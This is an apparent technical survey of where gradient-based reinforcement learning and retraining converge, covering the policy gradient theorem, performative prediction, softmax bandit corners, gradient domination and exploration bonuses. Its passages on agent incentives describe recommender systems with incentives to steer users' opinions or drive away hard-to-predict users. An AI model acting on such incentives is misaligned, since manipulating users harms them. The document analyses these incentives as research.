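# Stationary points of gradient-based training and what a policy is pushed toward

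## Objectives, gradients and the points where training stops

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Game-playing programs and many robot controllers learn this way, as do language models in the later stages of their training. Most of these agents learn by gradient steps. The training procedure estimates which small change to the agent's adjustable numbers would raise its expected reward, makes that change, and repeats.

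Researchers often try to predict how a trained agent will behave by asking about its incentives. An agent that earns reward for clicks has an incentive to show people things they like, and it may also have an incentive to change them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Researchers usually identify these incentives by imagining the agent that scores best and looking at what it does. Training may not produce that agent, because gradient steps start from a particular policy and each step continues from where the last one ended. They can stop well short of the best-scoring behaviour, go past it, or never settle. "What training pushes an agent toward" can therefore mean at least two things, and we need some vocabulary to distinguish them.

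### Policy, return and objective

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, a reward arrives, and the environment moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's adjustable numbers, its parameters, set those probabilities; together they go by the symbol $\theta$. Among the policies that Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse, the most widely used is the softmax policy, with one parameter for every pair of state and action:

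$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\theta_{s,a})}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\theta_{s,a'})}$$

Raising one parameter makes its action likelier in its state and the other actions there less likely. No probability ever reaches exactly zero.

The *return* adds up rewards over time into one number, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 one step from now counts as 9. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, and a learner trained this way is called *myopic*. The *objective* $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy with parameters $\theta$, averaged over starting states and the randomness in the policy and the environment. In supervised learning, where a model learns to predict from examples, the objective is usually a loss to minimize, and everything below carries over with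 the sign flipped.

We write $V(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ onward, and $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

### Small steps uphill

Gradient ascent is the rule $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla J(\theta)$, where the gradient $\nabla J$ lists the slope of the objective $J$ in each parameter and $\eta$ is a small step size. In practice, each step is noisy because a training run estimates it from a sample of experience. The *update field* is the expected change at each value of $\theta$. If the samples estimate $\nabla J$ without bias, the update field is the gradient of the objective. Other update rules can have update fields that are not the gradient of any function. With two parameters, for example, an update field can circulate around a centre. If that field were a gradient, its function would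 increase all the way around the loop, which is impossible because the function must have the same value back at the starting point.

For the remaining terms one parameter is enough. Picture the objective as the height of a road running from left to right. The road climbs to a low hill at $\theta = 1$, dips into a valley at 2, climbs again, goes level for an instant at 3, carries on up to a higher hill at 4, and then falls away. The slope is zero at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and these are the *stationary points*. Both hilltops are *local optima*, because no small change improves on them, although from the low hill a distant point is better. The level spot at 3 is a *saddle point*: a step to the right improves the objective and a step to the left worsens it. (The name comes from the two-parameter case, where such a point looks like a mountain pass.)

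Training that starts at $\theta = 0$, or anywhere else to the left of the valley at 2, climbs the low hill and stops there. The low hill is therefore an *attractor*, and everything to the left of 2 is its *basin*. Training that starts exactly at 2 stays there only until the first bit of noise. From 2.5, it moves more and more slowly toward the level spot at 3, and without noise it never gets past. With a little noise, it usually gets past 3 and goes on to the high hill at 4, where the best policy is. So whether training finds the best policy depends on where it starts and how noisy it is.

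Some objectives have no stationary point. Consider one state with two actions, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and a softmax policy that takes the rewarded action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of the objective is $p(1-p)$, which is positive everywhere, so training increases $\theta$ without bound and the policy approaches always taking the rewarded action. That deterministic policy is the *limit policy* of the training run, even though no finite $\theta$ produces it. Agarwal and colleagues treat this optimum at infinity as the main difficulty in analysing softmax policies. Training can also be slow, because the slope is about 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.0001, so a policy that has nearly settled on the wrong action barely changes.

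The usual guarantee, which Agarwal and colleagues describe as folklore, is that the method converges to a stationary point if the objective is smooth enough and the gradient estimates are exact or unbiased. This guarantee does not specify which stationary point the method reaches or how good that point is. They also give a small decision process whose objective is not concave, so the standard theorems of convex optimisation do not apply.

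### The policy gradient theorem

To climb, a learner needs the slope, and in reinforcement learning the slope looks hard to get. A change in $\theta$ alters what the agent does in each state, and it also alters which states the agent gets into. The second effect runs through the environment, whose transition probabilities the agent typically does not know. A naive derivative would seem to need the derivative of the whole distribution of states, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that it does not:

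$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a|s)\, Q(s,a)$$

The factor $d(s) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$ measures how often the current policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. A state the policy never reaches contributes nothing to the gradient, however badly the policy would act there.

The factor $\nabla \pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. Probabilities add up to one, so these directions sum to zero over all the actions in a state. Adding the same constant to every $Q$ value in a state therefore does not change the policy gradient, which depends only on the differences between those values.

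The factor $Q(s,a)$ weights each direction by the total discounted reward that follows the action under the current policy. In each state, the gradient shifts probability toward the actions that lead to better returns, in proportion to how often the agent visits that state. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, a learner can estimate the sum from its own experience. The REINFORCE algorithm does this by running the policy and multiplying $\nabla \log \pi$ for each action taken by the return that followed.

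The proof shows where the missing derivative went. Start from $V(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) Q(s,a)$ and apply the product rule:

$$\nabla V(s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a|s)\, Q(s,a) + \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\, \nabla Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average of $V$ over the next state. The reward function and the transition probabilities do not contain $\theta$, so $\nabla Q(s,a)$ is just $\gamma$ times the average of $\nabla V$ at the next state. The gradient at $s$ is therefore a local term, for the choice made at $s$, plus a discounted average of the gradient one step later. We can substitute the same expression for that later gradient, and repeat this for each gradient after it. Each substitution adds the local term of a state one step further on, multiplied by another $\gamma$ and by the probability of getting there. For a given state, these multipliers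 sum to $d(s)$. The state distribution enters as a count of how often each local term recurs, and the proof never differentiates it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a shorter derivation that starts with the probability of a whole trajectory. That probability is a product of policy factors and environment factors. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to $\theta$ removes every environment term.

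Policy gradients take into account the effect of actions on later states. Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 immediately and leads to an empty room. The right door gives no immediate reward, but in the room behind it the agent collects 10 on the next step. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let $p$ be the probability of going right. Then $Q$ is 1 for the left door and 9 for the right, the objective is $(1-p) + 9p = 1 + 8p$, and its slope in $p$ is 8, so training pushes the agent to the right. It does so only because of the reward in the room behind the right door, which enters the gradient through $Q$.

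One can also do the sum the naive way. The objective equals $\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\, r(s,a)$, that is, visits times immediate reward, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a|s)\, r(s,a) + \sum_s \nabla d(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\, r(s,a)$$

In the hall, the part that holds the visited states fixed contributes $-1$, because going right gives up the immediate point. The part with $\nabla d$ contributes $+9$, because going right more often means more visits to the room with the reward. The two parts sum to $8$, as before. The theorem combines them in one expression by replacing the immediate reward $r$ with the full return $Q$. A myopic learner, with $\gamma = 0$ in its $Q$, keeps only the $-1$ term and learns to go left.

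According to *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019), an update that leaves out the discounting inside $d(s)$ no longer accounts properly for how changing the policy shifts the state distribution.

Sutton and colleagues also proved that the gradient tends to zero if rewards are bounded and the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. They present this as convergence to a locally optimal policy, but the gradient is also zero at a local minimum or a saddle point.

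### When the data depend on the parameters

The split in the hall example is not special to reinforcement learning. It turns up wherever a model changes the data that it later learns from. A bank's credit model may lead customers to open more credit lines, and a published traffic forecast sends drivers onto the road it called empty. Write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on a data point $z$. The parameters then appear in two places, which Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, separate by giving each its own argument:

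$$L(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_2)}\, \ell(z;\theta_1)$$

Here $\theta_1$ belongs to the model and $\theta_2$ to the data. The quantity of real interest is $L(\theta,\theta)$, the loss of a model on the data it brings about, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta,\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta)}_{\text{fixed-data gradient}} + \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_2} L(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big|_{\theta_1=\theta_2=\theta}}_{\text{distribution term}}$$

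The *fixed-data gradient* is the slope calculated as if the data stayed the same. The *distribution term* is the slope that comes from changes in the data. The *full gradient* is the sum of the two.

Ordinary supervised retraining drops the distribution term. A team collects data under the current model, updates the model on those data, deploys the new version and collects again. Each round uses up-to-date data, so the procedure reacts to shifts after they happen, but the update does not account for the shift that the next change of parameters will cause.

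Pricing, an example from *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026), shows most clearly how much this matters. A seller sets a profit margin $\theta$, and the data are the resulting sales. Suppose average sales are $10 - \theta$, so that expected profit is $\theta(10-\theta)$. If sales did not change, raising the margin by one unit would add $10 - \theta$ to profit. This is the fixed-data gradient of profit, and it is positive for any margin below 10. The distribution term is $-\theta$, the profit lost because customers leave. The full gradient, $10 - 2\theta$, is zero at a margin of 5, where profit is 25. Retraining in small steps keeps raising the margin to 10, where sales and profit are zero.

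The same factor of two appears in the general case that Izzo and colleagues work through, where the loss is $z\theta$ and the data have mean $a_1\theta + a_0$. The optimum is at $-a_0/(2a_1)$, while gradient steps on current data, if they converge, converge to $-a_0/a_1$. Repeatedly retraining to the best model for the latest data can do even worse. For some values of $a_0$ and $a_1$, it alternates indefinitely between the two ends of the allowed range.

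A resting point of retraining is *performatively stable* when the model is the best one for the data it brings about, with those data held fixed. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the term and distinguishes such points from models that are optimal when their influence on the data is taken into account. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the available data contain no evidence against the current model. They also note that a model can reach a low loss either by doing well on the current data, which they call learning, or by changing the data so that a low loss is easier to reach, which they call steering. The fixed-data gradient covers only learning, and the distribution term accounts for steering.

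A reinforcement learner gets its distribution term with almost no extra work, but a supervised learner does not. In a Markov decision process, the policy affects the data only through its actions, and the learner knows the probability of each action it took, so it can weight the actions by what followed. The seller has no such record, because nobody knows the function from prices to demand. A single batch of sales at one price does not reveal the distribution term, so the seller has to estimate it by trying different parameters. Izzo and colleagues compare data from past deployments, while Hamaguchi and colleagues deliberately deploy slightly altered models and measure how the data respond.

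### Incentives from optimal policies, or from the learning process

The main tool in formal work on agents' incentives is the causal influence diagram, and most of this work does not consider update rules. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to read incentives off a graph. The nodes are variables and the arrows are causal influences, with no loops. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes what it tries to maximise, and chance nodes everything else. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it decides. A policy specifies how the agent makes its decisions, and an optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utilities. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise its problem.

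*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines incentives by what all optimal policies have in common. There is a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy changes its decision under some change to that variable. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing it is a means to utility. For example, a system might choose posts to show a user and get utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions. To test for an incentive on those opinions, we keep the posts that an optimal policy chose but give the user the opinions that some other selection of posts would have produced. If this changes the expected number of clicks for every optimal policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

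A diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a utility node. "Admits" means only that some choice of numbers for the diagram produces the incentive, so this test can flag an incentive that a particular system does not have. The test also suggests how to remove an incentive. If the designers reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, they remove the path through the influenced opinions and therefore the incentive.

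*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a definition that follows the same pattern, for settings where a person's preferences can change over time. An objective creates an incentive to influence those preferences if every optimal policy makes them develop differently than they would under an inactive policy.

The training method still plays some part in this approach, since different methods can call for different diagrams. *MONA* (2025), for instance, compares an ordinary reinforcement learner with a myopic one that optimises only the reward and approval for its current step. By the path test, the ordinary learner has control incentives on all later states and rewards, while the myopic learner has them only on those of the current step. But once the diagram is drawn, the incentives depend only on the optimal policies. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues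 explicitly assumes perfect rationality. It calls this assumption almost always unrealistic, but keeps it on the ground that rational behaviour is a limit that increasing intelligence approaches.

The alternative is to ask where the learning process leads. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines some of the terms for this. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a recommender scored on predicting clicks would do better if its hard-to-predict users left, so an incentive to drive them away is present. If the learning algorithm never takes account of how recommendations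 change who comes back, the incentive can stay hidden however long training lasts.

This approach requires knowing the update field, its resting points and their basins, and the starting point. It can be turned into a formal definition using the limit policies of training, though that definition faces its own objections. The two approaches can give different answers about the same system. For the seller, the optimal policy is a margin of 5, but retraining on current sales moves the margin toward 10. On the road with two hills, the optimal policy is at 4, but a learner that starts at 0 ends at 1.

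## One agent: when a vanishing gradient means an optimal policy, and when it does not

The easiest learner to analyse makes a single choice. It picks one of several actions, receives that action's reward, and the episode ends. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Under a softmax policy, the gradient for the parameter of action $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big)$$

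Here $r(a)$ is the reward of action $a$, $J$ is the average reward under the current policy, and $r(a) - J$ is the action's *advantage*. Training raises the parameters of actions that do better than average and lowers the others, in proportion to how often the policy already takes them. If the policy rarely takes a good action, training therefore raises that action's parameter only slightly.

### Three actions and a slow corner

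Suppose there are three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy takes them with probabilities 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. Its average reward is 0.721.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Advantage | 0.279 | 0.179 | −0.721 |
| Gradient (change in parameter) | 0.0028 | 0.1414 | −0.1442 |
| Resulting change in probability | −0.0008 | 0.0462 | −0.0454 |

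The best action's probability falls even though its parameter rises, because softmax probabilities depend on the differences between parameters, and the second action's parameter rises about fifty times as fast. The average reward still improves, because nearly all the available gain at this point comes from making the third action less likely.

If training follows the exact gradient from here, the best action's probability shrinks about twentyfold, to roughly 0.0005. It starts to rise only once the third action has become even less likely. With a step size of 0.4, the decline lasts around 15,000 steps.

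The possible policies form a triangle whose corners are the three deterministic policies. The gradient is zero at every corner, because two of the actions have probability zero there and the third has zero advantage, since its reward is the average reward. The gradient is never zero inside the triangle, because that would require all three actions to have the same reward. So the corners are the only stationary points, and two of the three are suboptimal. A softmax policy can reach them only in the limit.

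Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, used exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, on a problem of this kind with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it first moved toward the corner of the second action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave. In another run with exact gradients and five actions, the policy stayed near a suboptimal corner for about 8 million steps.

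They also prove an inequality that shows what a small gradient can and cannot mean. If $a^*$ is the best action and $J^*$ its reward, then

$$\|\nabla J\| \;\ge\; \pi(a^*)\,(J^* - J)$$

So a tiny gradient means that the policy is nearly optimal or that it almost never takes the best action. The factor $\pi(a^*)$ is necessary. With rewards 5, 4 and 4 and probabilities $2\epsilon$, $\tfrac12 - 2\epsilon$ and $\tfrac12$, the gradient's norm is at most $3\epsilon$, but for small $\epsilon$ the policy's expected reward is almost 1 below the optimum.

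Mei and colleagues also prove that, with exact gradients, the probability of the best action does not shrink to zero during training. If $c$ is the lowest value this probability takes, the shortfall after $t$ steps is at most $1/(c^2 t)$. So when there is only one choice to make, the limit policy is optimal from any starting point. But the bound is weak when $c$ is small. In the example above, $c$ is about 0.0005, so $1/c^2$ is more than four million, and the bound is uninformative for the first four million steps. A uniform starting policy avoids this, because $c$ is then at least one over the number of actions.

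### A faster way out, with different resting points

The escape is slow because, near the corner of the second action, the third action lowers the average reward below 0.9, which gives the second action a positive advantage. Since the policy takes the second action nearly all the time, that action's parameter grows at almost full speed. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) addresses this by multiplying each action's term in the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the action's "delight", the product of its advantage and its *surprisal*, $-\log \pi(a)$. A rare action's term keeps most of its size if the advantage is positive and loses nearly all of it if the advantage is negative. In the limiting version, every action with a negative advantage drops out of the gradient.

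For this limiting version, they prove that near a suboptimal corner, the best action's parameter rises faster than the dominant action's. The time to leave the neighbourhood then grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two actions' probabilities. The proof assumes that the best action has at least $1/K$ of the probability that is not on the dominant action, where $K$ is the number of actions.

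The example above does not meet that condition, and the best action's probability still falls under the modified update, at a little under a fifth of the original speed. Mei and Osband describe the region where the best action loses ground as having measure zero, which seems too strong. Near the corner, this region consists of policies with $\pi(1)$ below some multiple of $\pi(3)^2$. It is thin but has positive area, and the example lies in it.

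Their experiments support the practical claim. In a three-action problem, they shrank the gap between the two best rewards from 0.5 to 0.01. The ordinary gradient's escape time grew faster than the inverse of the gap, while the modified update's escape time grew roughly in proportion to that inverse. They also trained a small neural network for up to 10,000 steps to label every handwritten digit with the same wrong digit, then used each method to retrain it. The longer the bad training had lasted, the worse the ordinary policy gradient did after 10,000 steps of retraining, while the modified method ended with about the same error every time.

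The same paper contains a case where the modification does harm. An agent lands in one of two situations with equal probability and can act or abstain. Acting gives +10 in the first situation and −100 in the second, and abstaining gives 0 in both. The policy has a single parameter, so its probability $p$ of acting is the same in both situations. The expected reward is $-45p$, and the agent should never act. The two expected updates are

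$$\text{ordinary: } -45\,p(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{modified: } 5\,p(1-p)(1-11p)$$

The ordinary gradient is negative everywhere and takes $p$ to zero. The modified update escapes corners faster, but its limiting version drops the negative-advantage terms, including the large penalty for acting in the second situation. This creates an attractor at $p = 1/11$, where the agent loses about 4 per episode and the objective has no stationary point. The problem cannot arise with one parameter for each state and action, but neural networks normally share parameters across states. Mei and Osband treat the example as a limitation of their theorem, and the digit experiment, which used a shared network, suggests that the harm is not typical.

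### Many states and gradient domination

With many states, the gradient for one state and action has an extra factor. Writing $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ for the advantage, it is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = d(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)$$

where $d(s)$ again measures how often the policy visits the state. A policy is optimal from every state if no action anywhere has a positive advantage. But the gradient shows each advantage multiplied by two numbers that can be close to zero, so an excellent action can stay out of sight because the policy rarely takes it or because the policy rarely gets to the state where it is available.

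The factor $\pi(a|s)$ comes from the softmax, and using the probabilities themselves as parameters removes it. The derivative for each probability is then $d(s)Q(s,a)$. Projected gradient ascent takes a step along the gradient, then moves the probabilities to the nearest values that are non-negative and sum to one. Agarwal and colleagues prove a *gradient domination* lemma here, which bounds how far a policy can be from optimal by how much slope remains.

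The proof starts from an exact identity. Run the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and at each step note the advantage of its action as judged by the current policy $\pi$. Added up with discounting, these advantages equal the whole difference in value:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \sum_s d^*(s) \sum_a \pi^*(a|s)\,A(s,a)$$

Here $d^*$ counts the visits of the optimal policy, while $A$ belongs to the current one. Replacing the inner average by the largest advantage in each state can only increase the right-hand side. Multiplying and dividing by $d(s)$, and pulling out the largest ratio, then gives

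$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{d(s)} \;\cdot\; \sum_s d(s)\,\max_a A(s,a)$$

The sum on the right is the slope of the objective in the direction from the current policy toward the one that takes the highest-advantage action in every state. At a stationary point, no permitted direction has a positive slope, so the sum is zero. If the ratio is finite, the shortfall is also zero, so the policy is optimal even though the objective is not concave.

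Whether a vanishing gradient implies an optimal policy depends on the ratio. In the earlier example of the hall with two doors, the left door gives 1 at once and a reward of 10 waits behind the right door. Suppose the agent now gets the 10 only if it also presses a button in that room. With $p$ the probability of going right and $q$ the probability of pressing, the objective is $(1-p) + 9pq$. Its slope is $9q - 1$ in $p$ and $9p$ in $q$. A policy that always goes left and would never press has $p = q = 0$. Going right more often would lower the value because the agent would not press the button, and pressing more often would change nothing because the agent is never in the room. The policy is therefore stationary with a value of 1, although the best policy has a value of 9. The ratio is infinite here because the optimal policy visits the room and the current one does not.

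### Making every state a starting state

Choosing where training episodes begin can guarantee a finite ratio. If a fraction $\mu(s)$ of episodes start in state $s$, then $d(s)$ is at least $\mu(s)$ whatever the policy does. The ratio is then at most the largest value of $d^*(s)/\mu(s)$, which doesn't depend on the current policy. Agarwal and colleagues call this quantity, with $d^*$ rescaled to sum to one, the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. If the optimal policy spends a fifth of its discounted time in a state where one training episode in a thousand begins, the coefficient is at least 200. They bound the number of steps projected gradient ascent needs by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$, the required accuracy and this coefficient.

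Changing the starting states does not change which policy is best, because some policy is optimal from every state at once. Suppose a tenth of the episodes in the hall example begin in the room with the button. The slope in $q$ is then at least 1 even if the agent never goes right. Once $q$ rises above $1/9$, the right door becomes the better one and $p$ rises too.

The lemma does not apply directly to softmax policies. The gradient with respect to the softmax parameters can go to zero because $\pi(a|s)$ does, even while the gradient with respect to the probabilities stays large. Agarwal and colleagues still prove that the value of every state converges to its optimal value, given exact gradients, a step size of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$, and $\mu(s) > 0$ for every state. They first show that no step lowers the value of any state, so all the values converge. They then suppose, for contradiction,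 that some action keeps a positive advantage in the limit. Its probability would have to vanish, which would force some parameters in that state to diverge, and they show that gradient ascent cannot produce the required divergence.

They left open whether the condition on starting states is necessary. Mei and colleagues showed that it cannot be dropped in general. In their counterexample, each state is a separate bandit problem in which every action leads back to the same state. If no episode starts in one of these states, its parameters never change, so the policy there never improves. The question remains open for problems in which every policy eventually settles into one common group of states.

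The hall example shows that the answer may matter little in practice. When all episodes start in the hall and we train a softmax policy with exact gradients from $p = 0.5$, $p$ never reaches zero, so $q$ keeps rising and the agent eventually learns to press the button. But $p$ falls first, to about 0.0009 if $q$ starts at 0.01 and to about $10^{-46}$ if $q$ starts at 0.001. In the second case, with a step size of 1, $p$ starts to rise only after more than $10^{45}$ steps. If a tenth of the episodes start in the room instead, $q$ rises from 0.001 to $1/9$ in about a thousand steps.

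### Convergence that takes too long

Good coverage of the states does not always rescue the softmax policy. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem in which training has every apparent help. The gradients are exact, the first policy is uniform, and episodes start in all states equally often, so the mismatch coefficient is at most the number of states $|\mathcal{S}|$. No state has more than three actions. For a step size $\eta$ below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$ they prove that training needs at least

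$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps before the average shortfall drops to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The exponent is itself exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

The problem is a chain of states in which learning at each state depends on learning at earlier ones. In a typical state, the first action ends the episode with a reward of about 1/2. The second does nearly the same but has a small chance of moving the agent two states back. The third gives no immediate reward and moves the agent one state back, where it can again stop for about 1/2 or continue. An agent that takes the third action every time receives nearly 1 at the far end of the chain, so that action is optimal everywhere.

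At the beginning of training, though, the policies in the earlier states are poor, and the third action is the worst. Its probability falls until the state two places back has nearly learned its own task. By then the probability is so low that it takes far longer to recover than it took to fall. Li and colleagues show that if the state two places back needs $T$ steps, a state needs at least on the order of $T^{1.5}$. Leaving constants aside, if one state takes $10^3$ steps, the states two, four, six and eight places further on take at least about $10^{4.5}$, $10^{6.8}$, $10^{10}$ and $10^{15}$.

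Here the best action's probability declines as it did in the three-action example, and the effect compounds along a chain. The slowness comes from the softmax parameters, since the polynomial guarantee for projected gradient ascent also covers this problem (after the rewards are rescaled). Both methods maximize the same function of the policy and differ only in their update fields.

The *natural policy gradient* also avoids this problem, by rescaling each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy. Agarwal and colleagues show that for a softmax policy, $d(s)$ and $\pi(a|s)$ both cancel, so the update adds a multiple of $A(s,a)$ to each parameter. In the three-action example, the update is proportional to the advantages 0.279, 0.179 and −0.721, and the best action's probability rises from the first step. They prove that the method gets within $\epsilon$ of the optimum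 in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ steps, however many states there are. This result assumes exact advantages, and a learner that estimates them from its own experience still has to try the actions.

### A chain where the gradient all but disappears

Agarwal and colleagues use a simpler chain of $H+2$ states to show that the mismatch coefficient in their lemma is needed. The agent starts at the left end. The only reward is at the right end, where the agent stays once it arrives and collects 1 at every step. In each of the $H$ states between, one action moves it right and three move it left. The discount factor is $H/(H+1)$, so rewards about $H$ steps away still count.

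Suppose the policy gives every action a positive probability but moves right less than a quarter of the time. Their proposition bounds the size of the gradient above by $(1/3)^{H/4}$ and the shortfall below by $(H+1)/8$, minus a negligible term. At $H = 600$, the gradient is below $10^{-71}$ and the policy falls short by at least 75 units of value. The true shortfall is closer to 221, the whole value of the best policy, because the agent earns practically nothing. It moves left at least three times as often as right, so each time it leaves the left end, its chance of reaching the right end before returning is on the order of $3^{-600}$.

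The proposition has a condition that is easy to overlook. It covers derivatives of order $k$ only for

$$k \le \frac{H}{40 \log(2H)} - 1$$

With natural logarithms, the proposition covers the gradient ($k=1$) for $H \ge 562$. For $H = 100$, the formula would give a bound of about $10^{-12}$, but the proposition does not apply. The random-walk argument still suggests that the gradient is tiny.

The condition also matters for methods that escape saddle points. At an ordinary saddle point the gradient is zero but the second derivatives, which measure curvature, are not. These methods look for a direction that curves upward, or add noise and rely on the curvature to amplify it. In the chain, both the gradient and the curvature are vanishingly small. At $H = 600$ the proposition bounds only the gradient. From $H = 900$ it also bounds the second derivatives, which are below $10^{-107}$ at that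 length, and for longer chains it bounds derivatives of ever higher order. An escape method therefore has too little curvature to use, and a learner that estimates its gradient from experience would almost certainly measure exactly zero.

This is consistent with gradient domination, because all episodes start at the left end, which makes the mismatch coefficient infinite. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states solve the chain with a polynomial number of samples. The chain is hard for methods that look for a policy with a small gradient, because almost any policy that usually moves left has one.

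### Entropy, exploration bonuses and lookahead

Practitioners have long dealt with bad stationary points by changing the training objective. The most common addition is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. For a single choice with bonus weight $\tau$, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$ instead of putting all its probability on one action. This policy is the only stationary point at finite parameters. Mei and colleagues prove that training converges to it exponentially fast, compared with a rate of only $1/t$ for the plain gradient. In their five-action problem with the 8-million-step delay, a bonus of weight 0.2 made convergence much faster.

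With the bonus, the policy at the new stationary point is not quite optimal. With the rewards 1, 0.9 and 0 and a weight of 0.2, training ends at probabilities of about 0.62, 0.38 and 0.004, with an average reward of 0.96. A weight of 0.05 raises the average reward to 0.99. Training can also start with the bonus and switch it off later, and Mei and colleagues prove that this works for a single choice. How long the first phase must last depends on the gap between the two best rewards, which the learner does not know.

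Agarwal and colleagues analyse a harsher penalty, a *log barrier*, which goes to infinity as any action's probability goes to zero. They show that wherever the gradient of the penalised objective is small enough, each action with a positive advantage has a probability of at least $1/(2|\mathcal{A}|)$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The factor $\pi(a|s)$ can then no longer make the gradient for a good action nearly vanish, so nearly stationary policies are nearly optimal. But the guarantee still contains the mismatch coefficient, because keeping all the actions in use does not take the agent to distant states. In the chain, a uniform policy moves right one time in four and almost never reaches the end.

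Other bonuses reward the agent for visiting unusual states. In *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024) compare the two kinds by whether the modified objective has a single stationary point, its maximum, and by how much true return the policy at that maximum gives up. Their example is a car that starts at rest in the higher of two valleys separated by a peak and earns more reward the lower it sits. The policy's two parameters set how strongly it steers toward the lower valley and how much random noise it adds. Without a bonus, the best policy has a return of 71.8, and a local optimum has a return of 62.2.

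| Bonus | Weight | Return at the new maximum | Return at the remaining local optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| Unusual positions | 0.05 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Unusual positions | 0.1 | 71.7 | no local optimum left |
| Unusual positions | 1 | 68.6 | no local optimum left |
| Action entropy | 0.01 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Action entropy | 0.1 | 69.1 | 58.6 |
| Action entropy | 0.5 | 64.1 | no local optimum left |

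At the right weight, the bonus for unusual positions removes the local optimum with almost no loss in performance. Of the weights Bolland and colleagues show for the entropy bonus, only the largest removes it, and the policy at the new maximum is hardly better than the one at the local optimum. They connect this to an older theorem that a bonus that preserves the optimal policy in every decision process must leave the objective unchanged, including its local optima. The right weight therefore depends on the problem.

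The bonus for unusual positions depends on how often the current policy visits each position, which the learner must estimate in practice. Learning algorithms also typically ignore how changing the policy changes the bonus, so their updates do not follow the full gradient of the modified objective.

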